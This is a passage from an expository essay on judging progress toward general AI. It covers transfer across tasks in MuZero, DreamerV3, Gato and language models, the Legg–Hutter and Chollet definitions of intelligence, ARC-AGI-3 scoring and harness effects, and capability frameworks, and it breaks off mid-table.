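A tree search then explores possible futures using these functions instead of the real rules. During training, MuZero predicts five moves ahead, and the training procedure corrects its predictions using the rewards it received, the moves its search favored and the later course of the game. The hidden state only has to contain the information needed for these predictions, so it does not have to resemble a board.

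MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, it beat the previous best method on 42. In one Go experiment, MuZero searched for up to ten seconds a move, although it had searched for only about a tenth of a second a move during training. It still played as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. The learned model was therefore accurate enough for much larger searches than those used in training.

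MuZero planned without the rules that AlphaZero was given, which is a good answer to Marcus's point about the rules. This result also counts against his guess that one system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either AlphaZero or DQN. But MuZero kept the tree search and the convolution, and its designers still adjusted some settings, such as the number of simulations per search, which was 800 for board games and 50 for Atari.

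MuZero does not show transfer either, because it learned separate network weights for each game. Training on chess gave it no advantage in shogi, even though the two games have similar boards and several similar pieces. Removing built-in knowledge let the same learning procedure work in more domains, but each trained network could still play only one game.

### DreamerV3: more than 150 tasks with fixed settings

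DreamerV3 extended the same kind of generality much further. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested it in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots, 3D mazes and Minecraft. The work later appeared in *Nature* as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

DreamerV3 has three networks. The world model compresses what the agent observes into a short description, then predicts how the description will change after each action and what reward will follow. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the reward to come. The actor and critic learn mainly from short sequences that the world model predicts. When DreamerV3 plays, it uses the actor's chosen action without a tree search.

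Reinforcement learning programs often need new settings for each domain because the numbers they deal with vary so much in size. DreamerV3 compresses large values with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

DreamerV3 compresses numerical observations with a logarithmic function that turns 1 into about 0.7, 1,000 into 6.9 and 1,000,000 into 13.8. It predicts rewards on a similarly spaced scale. Other adjustments keep the balance between exploring and collecting rewards roughly the same in every domain.

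With the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 beat specialised methods on most of the benchmarks. Its best-known result was in Minecraft, where getting a diamond requires obtaining 12 items in sequence, starting with wood. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found a diamond without human examples within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. The researchers had also made it easier to break blocks, which normally requires holding a key down for some time.

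In a news story that Scientific American (2025) reprinted, Keyon Vafa, a computer scientist at Harvard, accurately described the paper as being about training "a single algorithm" to do well on diverse tasks, and called the results fantastic. The robot agent did not inherit the Minecraft agent's skills, and Hafner and colleagues list a single world model for all domains as future work.

One experiment with DreamerV3 suggests a way to carry learning from one domain to another. The system's success depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it observed, which requires no rewards, so a later version might learn about the world from ordinary video before it has a task. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) pursue this idea with Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. In October 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* still presented reusable knowledge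 of objects and physics as something a generalist agent should acquire.

### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato used a single network, with the same weights, to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, explain that it works much like a language model. A program converts text, pieces of images, button presses and the movements of a robot's joints into one long sequence of symbols, and Gato learns to predict the next word or action. Most of its training data were recordings of specialist programs, so it learned by imitation. At the start of a task, it usually received part of a successful example to show it what to do.

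On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's performance, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. But its breadth made it weaker at Atari. It reached the average human score on 23 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Reed and colleagues, who had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, thought a larger network might close the gap.

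#### Did the tasks help each other?

Reed and colleagues tested transfer directly on a smaller version of Gato. They removed four tasks from the training data and trained several copies: one on all the remaining data, one only on data from the same domain as the removed task, and one only on text and images. They then gave these copies and an untrained one a limited number of demonstrations of each removed task.

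| New task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All data helped most, then the same domain; text and images did not help |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Same order, with a smaller gap; text and images alone made the result worse |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | The same domain was enough; text and images also helped |
| Boxing on Atari | The fresh copy seemed to do best |

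Training on data from other domains therefore worked better than same-domain training in two of the four tasks. The apple task still gives some evidence of distant transfer, since captions and photographs helped an agent move around a simulated world. Reed and colleagues suggest that they helped because the task's images look fairly natural, while the boxing game's images look like nothing else in the data. Four tasks are too few to estimate how often such transfer happens.

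The largest gain was on a real robot. Gato had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and the researchers gave it 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green. It succeeded 60% of the time, while a program trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato was also trained on simulated examples of the new task, so not all of the difference came from its earlier training. The two tasks were also very similar, with the same arm and basic movements.

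*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared network. Later work suggests that the order of training matters. In *SEAgent* (2025), a system that learns to operate computer programs, an agent trained on all the programs together did worse than agents that specialised in one program each. A second generalist first learned to imitate the specialists' successes, then practised on several programs. It beat both the first generalist and the combined specialists. Some of its advantage may have come from the extra practice, but combining what the specialists had learned did not hold it back.

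### From mathematics to other abilities

Language models are harder to test because developers train them on text from nearly every domain at once. Researchers therefore have no model trained without computer code or science questions to use for comparison. Instead, they train an existing model further on one subject and measure the effect on its other abilities.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether learning carries over from mathematics to other domains. They first compared more than 20 models already trained to reason, and found that many that had improved at mathematics had not improved elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning,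 it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

The table gives average scores out of 100. "Other reasoning" covers science, coding, planning and medical questions, and "non-reasoning" includes following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. The fine-tuning scores are for the copy of the model that imitated long, step-by-step solutions.

| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
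|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both improved performance on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning also raised the non-reasoning score, but fine-tuning cut it by more than half, a clear case of negative transfer.

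#### What the transfer index hides

Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a Transferability Index. For each group of tests, they calculate the average gain relative to the starting scores. The index is

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

With reinforcement learning, relative gains averaged 0.516 on the non-reasoning tests and 1.759 in mathematics, which gives an index of 29%. Most of the non-reasoning gain came from one test of questions about conversations, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without that test, the index would be about 5%. A score of 10 is very low for this model, so before training it may have been answering in the wrong format rather than failing to understand the questions.

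The index is also misleading when the gain in mathematics is small, because it divides by that gain. On the non-reasoning tests, a copy that imitated short solutions has an index of −250%, and the copy that imitated long ones has −41%. Yet the first copy lost less, finishing with an average of 29.0 rather than 21.1. Its index is worse mainly because it learned little mathematics, so the individual scores are a better guide.

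#### Why reinforcement learning might transfer better

Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning disturbs a model less than fine-tuning does, because the model learns from answers it could already produce. They found that reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words less, but their measurements of its internal activity fit the explanation less well. On the non-reasoning tests, internal activity shifted by an average of 36.9 in the copy trained with reinforcement learning and 38.2 in the copy that imitated long solutions, even though the two copies' scores differed most on those tests.

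Later experiments give the explanation some support. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, and the model also improved on four standard mathematics tests. That improvement came with the reinforcement stage of training, not the imitation stage. The transfer was only between closely related mathematical skills.

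*ROSS* (2026) suggests that the source of the answers a model imitates may matter more for transfer than whether it learns by imitation. After further training on material from its own earlier attempts at mathematics, a newer Qwen model improved on every coding and instruction-following score measured. Those scores rose even more when the model simply imitated its own successful attempts. Training on code instead changed its mathematics scores little, with one competition score falling by 1.8 points and two others rising by 1.6 and 2.7.

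#### Which subjects help which

Transfer also depends on the subject. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports on models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles and then tested on all four. Training on logic raised the logic score to about 97%, while training on the other subjects left it at roughly 30%. Only training on puzzles raised the puzzle score much. One subject could help another without being helped in return, and the effects changed with the order of training.

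Researchers can also compare how training on each subject changes a model's internal numbers. If two subjects push the numbers in similar directions, training on one should help with the other. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that questions about tables of data pushed in a similar direction to science, logic and simulation problems. Mathematics and code pushed against almost every other subject, and most strongly against each other.

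That is hard to reconcile with Huan and colleagues' finding that training on mathematics raised a coding score from 29.7 to 40.6. But the two studies measured different things, and the direction of individual updates during mixed training need not predict the result of prolonged training on one subject. The models' starting points may also matter. The later study suggests that its models had already learned so much mathematics and code that more training only sharpened existing skills.

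A similar explanation may account for much of the positive transfer. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) attributes the strong transfer among mathematics, code and science to the large amount of each in the models' original training text. On this view, practice in mathematics helps a model use the science it learned from that text. Such practice would help much less with a subject that rarely appeared there, which fits the poor results for logic and puzzles.

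The models in these experiments are less capable than the leading commercial systems of 2026, which may transfer more of what they learn. The experiments still show that further training in one subject can improve a language model's work in others. DQN, AlphaZero and DreamerV3 did not demonstrate this between their games or tasks. It remains uncertain how much of the improvement would extend to a truly unfamiliar subject.

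### Where the anomaly detector belongs

Anodot's detector and HTM belong with DQN because each builds a separate model for every stream. When a customer adds a new stream, the detector benefits from its engineers' experience with earlier streams, but it starts learning from scratch.

The newer detectors that work without retraining, FoMo-0D, OutFormer and MOMEMTO, are closer to Gato because each uses one trained network in many domains, though only for one task. MOMEMTO's developers came closest to testing for transfer, since they evaluated it on domains left out of its training. But they did not compare it with a fresh copy trained only on the new domain, so we can't tell how much training on the other domains helped. Isolation Forest, which learns nothing from other domains, did almost as well in the same study's main comparison, so the benefit of that training may have been small.

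The missing experiment would be easy to run. The researchers could give MOMEMTO and a fresh copy of it the same few hours of data from the new domain and see which became accurate sooner. If MOMEMTO did, then working in more domains would have made it better at detecting anomalies, which is not true of Anodot's detector or HTM.

Learning to diagnose faults faster because of earlier training in detecting them would be a stronger sign of general ability than transfer within a single task. A detector that can only return an anomaly score cannot be tested this way until someone gives it a way to name a cause.

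## Judging a system by how efficiently it learns new tasks

Transfer tests show whether earlier learning helps a system in a new domain, but not how good at learning a system must be to count as generally intelligent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a formula for general learning ability in 2007. François Chollet proposed a rival definition in 2019 that accounts for how much practice and built-in knowledge a system needed. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games that tests Chollet's idea, appeared in March 2026. The best models scored under 1% at the time, but by September one had nearly full marks.

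### Legg and Hutter's measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, then picks its next action. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester cannot explain a task in words to every possible machine, which is also why people train dogs with rewards.

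Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

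Equal weights would not work because there are infinitely many environments. Giving simple ones more weight also favours agents that try simple explanations first, as Solomonoff's method does.

Suppose only three environments existed. In the first, the left of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, a button gives a reward only if the agent pressed the other one last time. The third is chess. A one-step learner records which button has given the most reward, and a two-step learner also considers its last action. A chess program plays chess perfectly but gets no reward in the other two environments.

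| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | One-step learner | Two-step learner | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternating pays | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Υ | | | 0.128 | 0.141 | 0.001 |

The one-step learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.5/32, or 0.128, more than a hundred times the chess program's score. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple learner that keeps a table of the reward each action has earned. Their measure therefore gives some support to the intuition that a crude system with many uses can be more intelligent than a system that excels at one task.

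The measure does not depend on how an agent gets its reward. A gigantic table of answers prepared in advance would score as well as a learner that worked the answers out. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care about what a system can do. They also leave computing power out of the definition. Slow learning lowers the score only because the agent misses rewards in the meantime.

Legg and Hutter's formula also gives no special weight to human abilities. They suggest that people might not score far above some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. A high score would therefore be impressive, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that a machine had a person's breadth of abilities.

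### The choice of reference machine

Like Solomonoff's method, the measure depends on the choice of programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the language adds or removes only a limited number of bits, but in this formula each bit halves or doubles a weight.

A language with a built-in command for chess might describe the chess environment in 2 bits, the left-button environment in 10 and the alternating one in 12. The chess program's score would then rise to 0.25, while both learners' scores would fall to about 0.001. This would reverse the ranking even though the agents are the same.

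*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes a 2009 proof that for any environment, there is a reference machine that favours it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any agent a computer can run, however foolish, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. It also shows that some reference machines put AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be optimal, close to the minimum.

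The construction gives great weight to an environment that stops all reward forever if the agent departs from some chosen behaviour, such as always pressing left. With that weighting, always pressing left is nearly the best policy. An agent that starts from the same weighting never presses the right button, so it never learns that the button is harmless in its actual environment. A program that only predicts a sequence does not have this problem, because it sees the next item whatever it guessed.

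Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter helped to invent it.

Legg and Hutter had seen part of the problem in 2007. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between them would barely change the scores of highly intelligent agents. They acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant way to pick the simplest machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* mentions a later proposal by Legg and Joel Veness to choose a symmetric weighting under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half. This fixes one point on the scale, but many weightings would meet that condition.

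The reply about simple machines is sensible in practice, since nobody would build chess into the language except to favour chess players, but it makes the measure depend on a judgement about which languages are natural. A tester would have to make a similar judgement anyway. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the formula is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A practical version has to use a sample of environments, and the tester must decide which ones to include.

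### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

A system can become skilled through enormous amounts of practice, or its programmers can build the skill in. Chollet wanted a definition of intelligence that neither method could satisfy, so he defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks they had no information about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

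The definition has three main terms. Priors are what the system already knows about a task before training. Experience is the relevant information it gains during training. Generalization difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond the training examples:

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

H is Kolmogorov complexity. S is the shortest program that performs the task well enough in the final test, and T is the shortest program that does best on the training examples. H(S | T) is the number of bits needed to turn T into S.

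Suppose a detector trains on a shop's weekday takings and then has to cover Saturdays too. If the shortest adequate detector takes 250 bits, and turning the best weekday detector into it takes 100 bits of changes, the difficulty is 100/250, or 0.4. If the shop never opened on Saturdays, the weekday detector would be good enough and the difficulty would be 0.

Chollet also measures priors and experience as shares of the solution. If we leave out the averaging over tasks and training histories, efficiency on one task is the difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. The table compares three invented systems that reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5.

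| System | Priors | Experience | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 |
| Largely hand-built program | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 |

The quick learner, the slow learner and the hand-built program would all score the same on an ordinary test of skill. By Chollet's definition, the quick learner is four times as intelligent as the slow one on this task, because it needed a sixth of the experience. The hand-built program needed little experience, but only because its programmers had supplied most of the answer.

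Real comparisons are harder. DQN practised each Atari game for far longer than the human tester did, but the tester had a lifetime of other experience, which nobody knows how to quantify. The formula also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so no program can compute it exactly.

Chollet also lets the evaluator decide how much each task matters. Someone interested in human-like intelligence can give weight only to tasks that matter to people. The weighting is as much a choice as picking a reference machine, but at least it is explicit.

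Chollet does not present the definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* notes that researchers also disagree about whether AGI would have to learn from as few examples as a person does. A machine that needed ten times as much practice as a person but could eventually learn every human job would fail a strict test of efficiency, yet it would change the world about as much as one that passed.

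### From puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet's 2019 paper came with a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the rules draw only on things children learn very early, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. This offers a practical way around the problem of measuring priors by limiting the useful ones to those everybody has.

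The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search over hand-written operations. The best competition score rose to 53.5% in 2024. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, and the best entry that year scored 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second.

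Some of that rise probably reflects familiarity with the format. The benchmark's files use a number for each colour. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the games, reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct numbers for the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A developer can also have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the correct solutions, which makes new puzzles less unfamiliar to it.

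The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, therefore moved from puzzles to games. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used by the foundation to test commercial models, and 55 are for its competition. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the public games alone.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the keys, the rules or the goal. The player has to work out by experiment what each action does, guess what counts as winning and plan a way to get there. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games contain no words or numbers, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. They also regarded two games as too similar to each other if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together.

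### How ARC-AGI-3 scores actions

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. For example, if five people finished a level, the baseline is the third-lowest count.

If the baseline is h actions and an AI system takes a actions, its score for the level is (h/a)². Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. A system that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100%, up to a cap. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. The next table shows the scores for an invented run through a five-level game.

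| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2/15 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3/15 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 40 | did not finish | 0% | 4/15 | 0% |
| 5 | 50 | did not reach | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |
| Game | | | | | 15% |

The system finished three of the game's five levels but scored only 15% on the game, because it missed the two levels that count most and was slow on two of the three it finished. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all the games.

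ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a system takes in the game, not its reasoning between moves or anything it learned before the test. It therefore measures only one part of Chollet's "experience", and it tests efficiency only to the extent that the games are new to the system.

Not everyone scores 100% either. When the foundation says humans can solve every game, it means that at least two out of ten testers solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

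### From under 1% to 62.7%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 had 0.10%.

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings to find out why. Most often, a model identified what an action did but could not use this to form a plan. In one game, Opus 4.7 soon learned that one key rotated a bucket and saw another key dip it in paint, but it never combined these actions to copy the target picture. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. Sometimes they won a level by luck. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character, and the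 same assumption ruined its second level.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% on the same games under the same standard conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote itself notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. Opus 4.7 had failed to put these things together.

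### Which harness gives the right score?

Astra also scored 99.9%, with a different harness. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools during a test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort.

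| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's performance more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the standard harness at the highest.

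OpenAI had raised the issue in July. Its engineers noticed that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's customers can use the same settings, and ChatGPT uses them.

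ARC Prize had good reasons to use a plain harness, which gives every company's model the same conditions and stops people from building the answer into the software. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. Much of the intelligence in the successful run came from the people who built the harness.

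The same objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, because remembering one's own reasoning helps with almost any task and involves no knowledge of these games. Human testers could also remember their thoughts from a minute earlier. The 99.9% is therefore the fairer measure of how well the whole system learns a new game, but progress since earlier models should be measured with scores from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in under two months.

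By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not label the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 is far above that model's standard-harness score. The November scores are therefore probably not standard-harness scores, and comparing them directly with the March scores would be unreliable.

Smaller and cheaper models from the same autumn mostly remained far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% on the games, and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. Both scored more than 60% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so doing well on those evidently does not guarantee doing well on the games.

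### What ARC Prize concluded

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed people by the benchmark's measure of efficiency, and called this a "step-function change" and "meaningful progress towards generalization".

Once a leading model had worked out the rules of a game, it generally needed about as few actions as a person. This also surprised the foundation, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

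OpenAI's president had called Astra AGI, but ARC Prize declined to do so. The organization had warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard after the fact. The games are small, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike much of human life. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

That seems right under the foundation's own definition of AGI, a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra met the efficiency requirement for one kind of skill, but even there its efficiency depends on what one counts. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra also had far more training than any person. If that training included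 many similar games, the private ones were less new to it than to the testers, and the score overstates how efficiently it learns.

Still, the result is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat patterns from their training. The designers built these games so that memorisation would not be enough to solve them, and for several months no leading model could.

### How an anomaly detector fares

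An anomaly detector would score zero on ARC-AGI-3 because it takes no actions. If it were given the screen frames, it would learn which ones were unusual, but it has no goal and cannot test what an action does.

Something like a detector can be useful as part of a player. StochasticGoose, the winning program in a 2025 preview competition, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and favored those. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%, well above the language models' scores at the launch, though on an earlier and much smaller set of games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes its approach as exploring as many actions as possible in the hope of winning by chance. Predicting changes helped the program explore, but it still needed a way to work out the goal.

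Legg and Hutter's measure also requires actions. They criticise tests that only ask for answers to fixed problems, such as continuing the sequence a, d, g, j, because succeeding in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator". A generous tester could count each of the detector's alerts as an action and reward the correct ones. The detector would then earn reward in environments that consist of monitoring a stream, and very little in others. It might well outrank a chess program, since many streams are simpler than chess, but the one-step learner in the toy example also outranked one, and it is clearly not a step toward AGI.

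Chollet's definition is more favorable to the detector in one respect. It doesn't penalize learning every new stream from scratch, because its formal version also has a system start each task with only its built-in knowledge. A program called CompressARC works this way. For each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, it starts a tiny network with random numbers and trains it on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, looking for the shortest description of the examples. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, but only 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

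The detector's weakness by this standard is its narrow range of tasks. CompressARC has to find a different rule for each puzzle and use it to draw an answer, whereas the detector only flags departures from a pattern. Anodot's engineers also chose the kinds of model the detector could use, so part of its quick learning on each stream comes from priors.

### A testbed for signal prediction

One proposed test of progress toward AGI would suit a data-agnostic learner much better. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) suggests that intelligence may arise from predicting raw signals, and lists twelve requirements that any generally intelligent system would have to meet. A public program, the Artificial General Intelligence Testbed, has one test for each requirement.

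The system receives a stream of ten-bit inputs and predicts the next one. The bits have no meaning, so knowledge of language or the world helps little. In one test, the system has to learn that a single bit turns on every seventh step, then adapt when it turns on every eighth. Another test corrupts one bit of a familiar sequence and checks whether the system can still predict what follows.

In the test of generalisation, the system receives several patterns that each move one place to the right at every step and then vanish. It then receives a new pattern, 0001001000, and must predict 0000100100. A system that has only memorised the earlier patterns will fail. To pass the testbed, a system must pass all twelve tests, including every one of 5,000 trials on each test that uses random inputs.

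HTM is an obvious candidate because it already predicts strings of ones and zeros. It also predates the testbed, and Šprogar considers a pass meaningful only if the system's designers did not know the tests. Designers who knew them could build in the rule that patterns move to the right. Šprogar reports that no independently verified system has passed.

Failing the test would not prove much, because some of its requirements are questionable. One requires a system to be unable to learn a repeating sequence in which the same bit is on twice in a row. Šprogar bases this on brain cells, which need a moment's rest after firing. But a system that could learn such sequences would fail for being able to learn too much, and it is hard to see why general intelligence should rule that out. Another requires every input to leave a permanent trace. As Šprogar acknowledges, no system with a fixed amount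 of memory can satisfy this exactly, so the test only checks for forgetting over a limited period.

A pass would not show that a system was intelligent either. Šprogar presents the requirements as necessary but not sufficient, and says that a plainly unintelligent system that met all of them would refute the hypothesis behind them. If HTM passed, it might be more intelligent than people had thought, or the twelve requirements might be too weak. The second explanation would be more likely, because the tests involve no goals or choice of actions.

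## Judging a system by the range of its abilities

Most claims that AGI has arrived are based on how much a system can do, not on how efficiently it learned. To check such a claim, a tester lists the abilities people have, measures the system on each one and compares the results with human scores, regardless of how long the system practised. The tester must choose which abilities to list, which people to use for comparison and how to combine the scores, and the verdict often depends on those choices.

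### Performance and breadth

In 2023 Google DeepMind presented a framework called Levels of AGI, which treats performance and breadth as separate scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise how it works. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or a limited set of them. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Either kind can reach any of these levels:

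| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About that of an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaGo, the Go program before AlphaZero, counts as a Virtuoso narrow system. The leading language models of 2024 count as Emerging AGI, so by this framework the lowest grade of AGI already existed then.

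An anomaly detector that spotted faults better than 99% of skilled adults would also be a Virtuoso narrow system. Making it more accurate could at most make it a Superhuman narrow one. Selling it to more industries would not make it general, because generality here depends on the range of tasks a system performs well.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard generality as a matter of degree and propose a finer scale for AI agents:

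| Grade | What the agent can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | |
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Closely related tasks with a common structure and type of objective | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in most human cognitive domains | |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | |

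A detector trained on one stream belongs at G.1. Its training procedure might qualify for G.2, since monitoring sales and monitoring heartbeats have much the same structure and aim, but the procedure would not reach G.3 no matter how many streams it could learn.

Each grade covers a wide range of systems. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3, although Claude could also operate a web browser and carry out longer plans. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record those differences in separate ratings for autonomy, effect on the environment and complexity of goals.

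### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by looking for groups of test scores that rise and fall together. The ten abilities are worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 means AGI.

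| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
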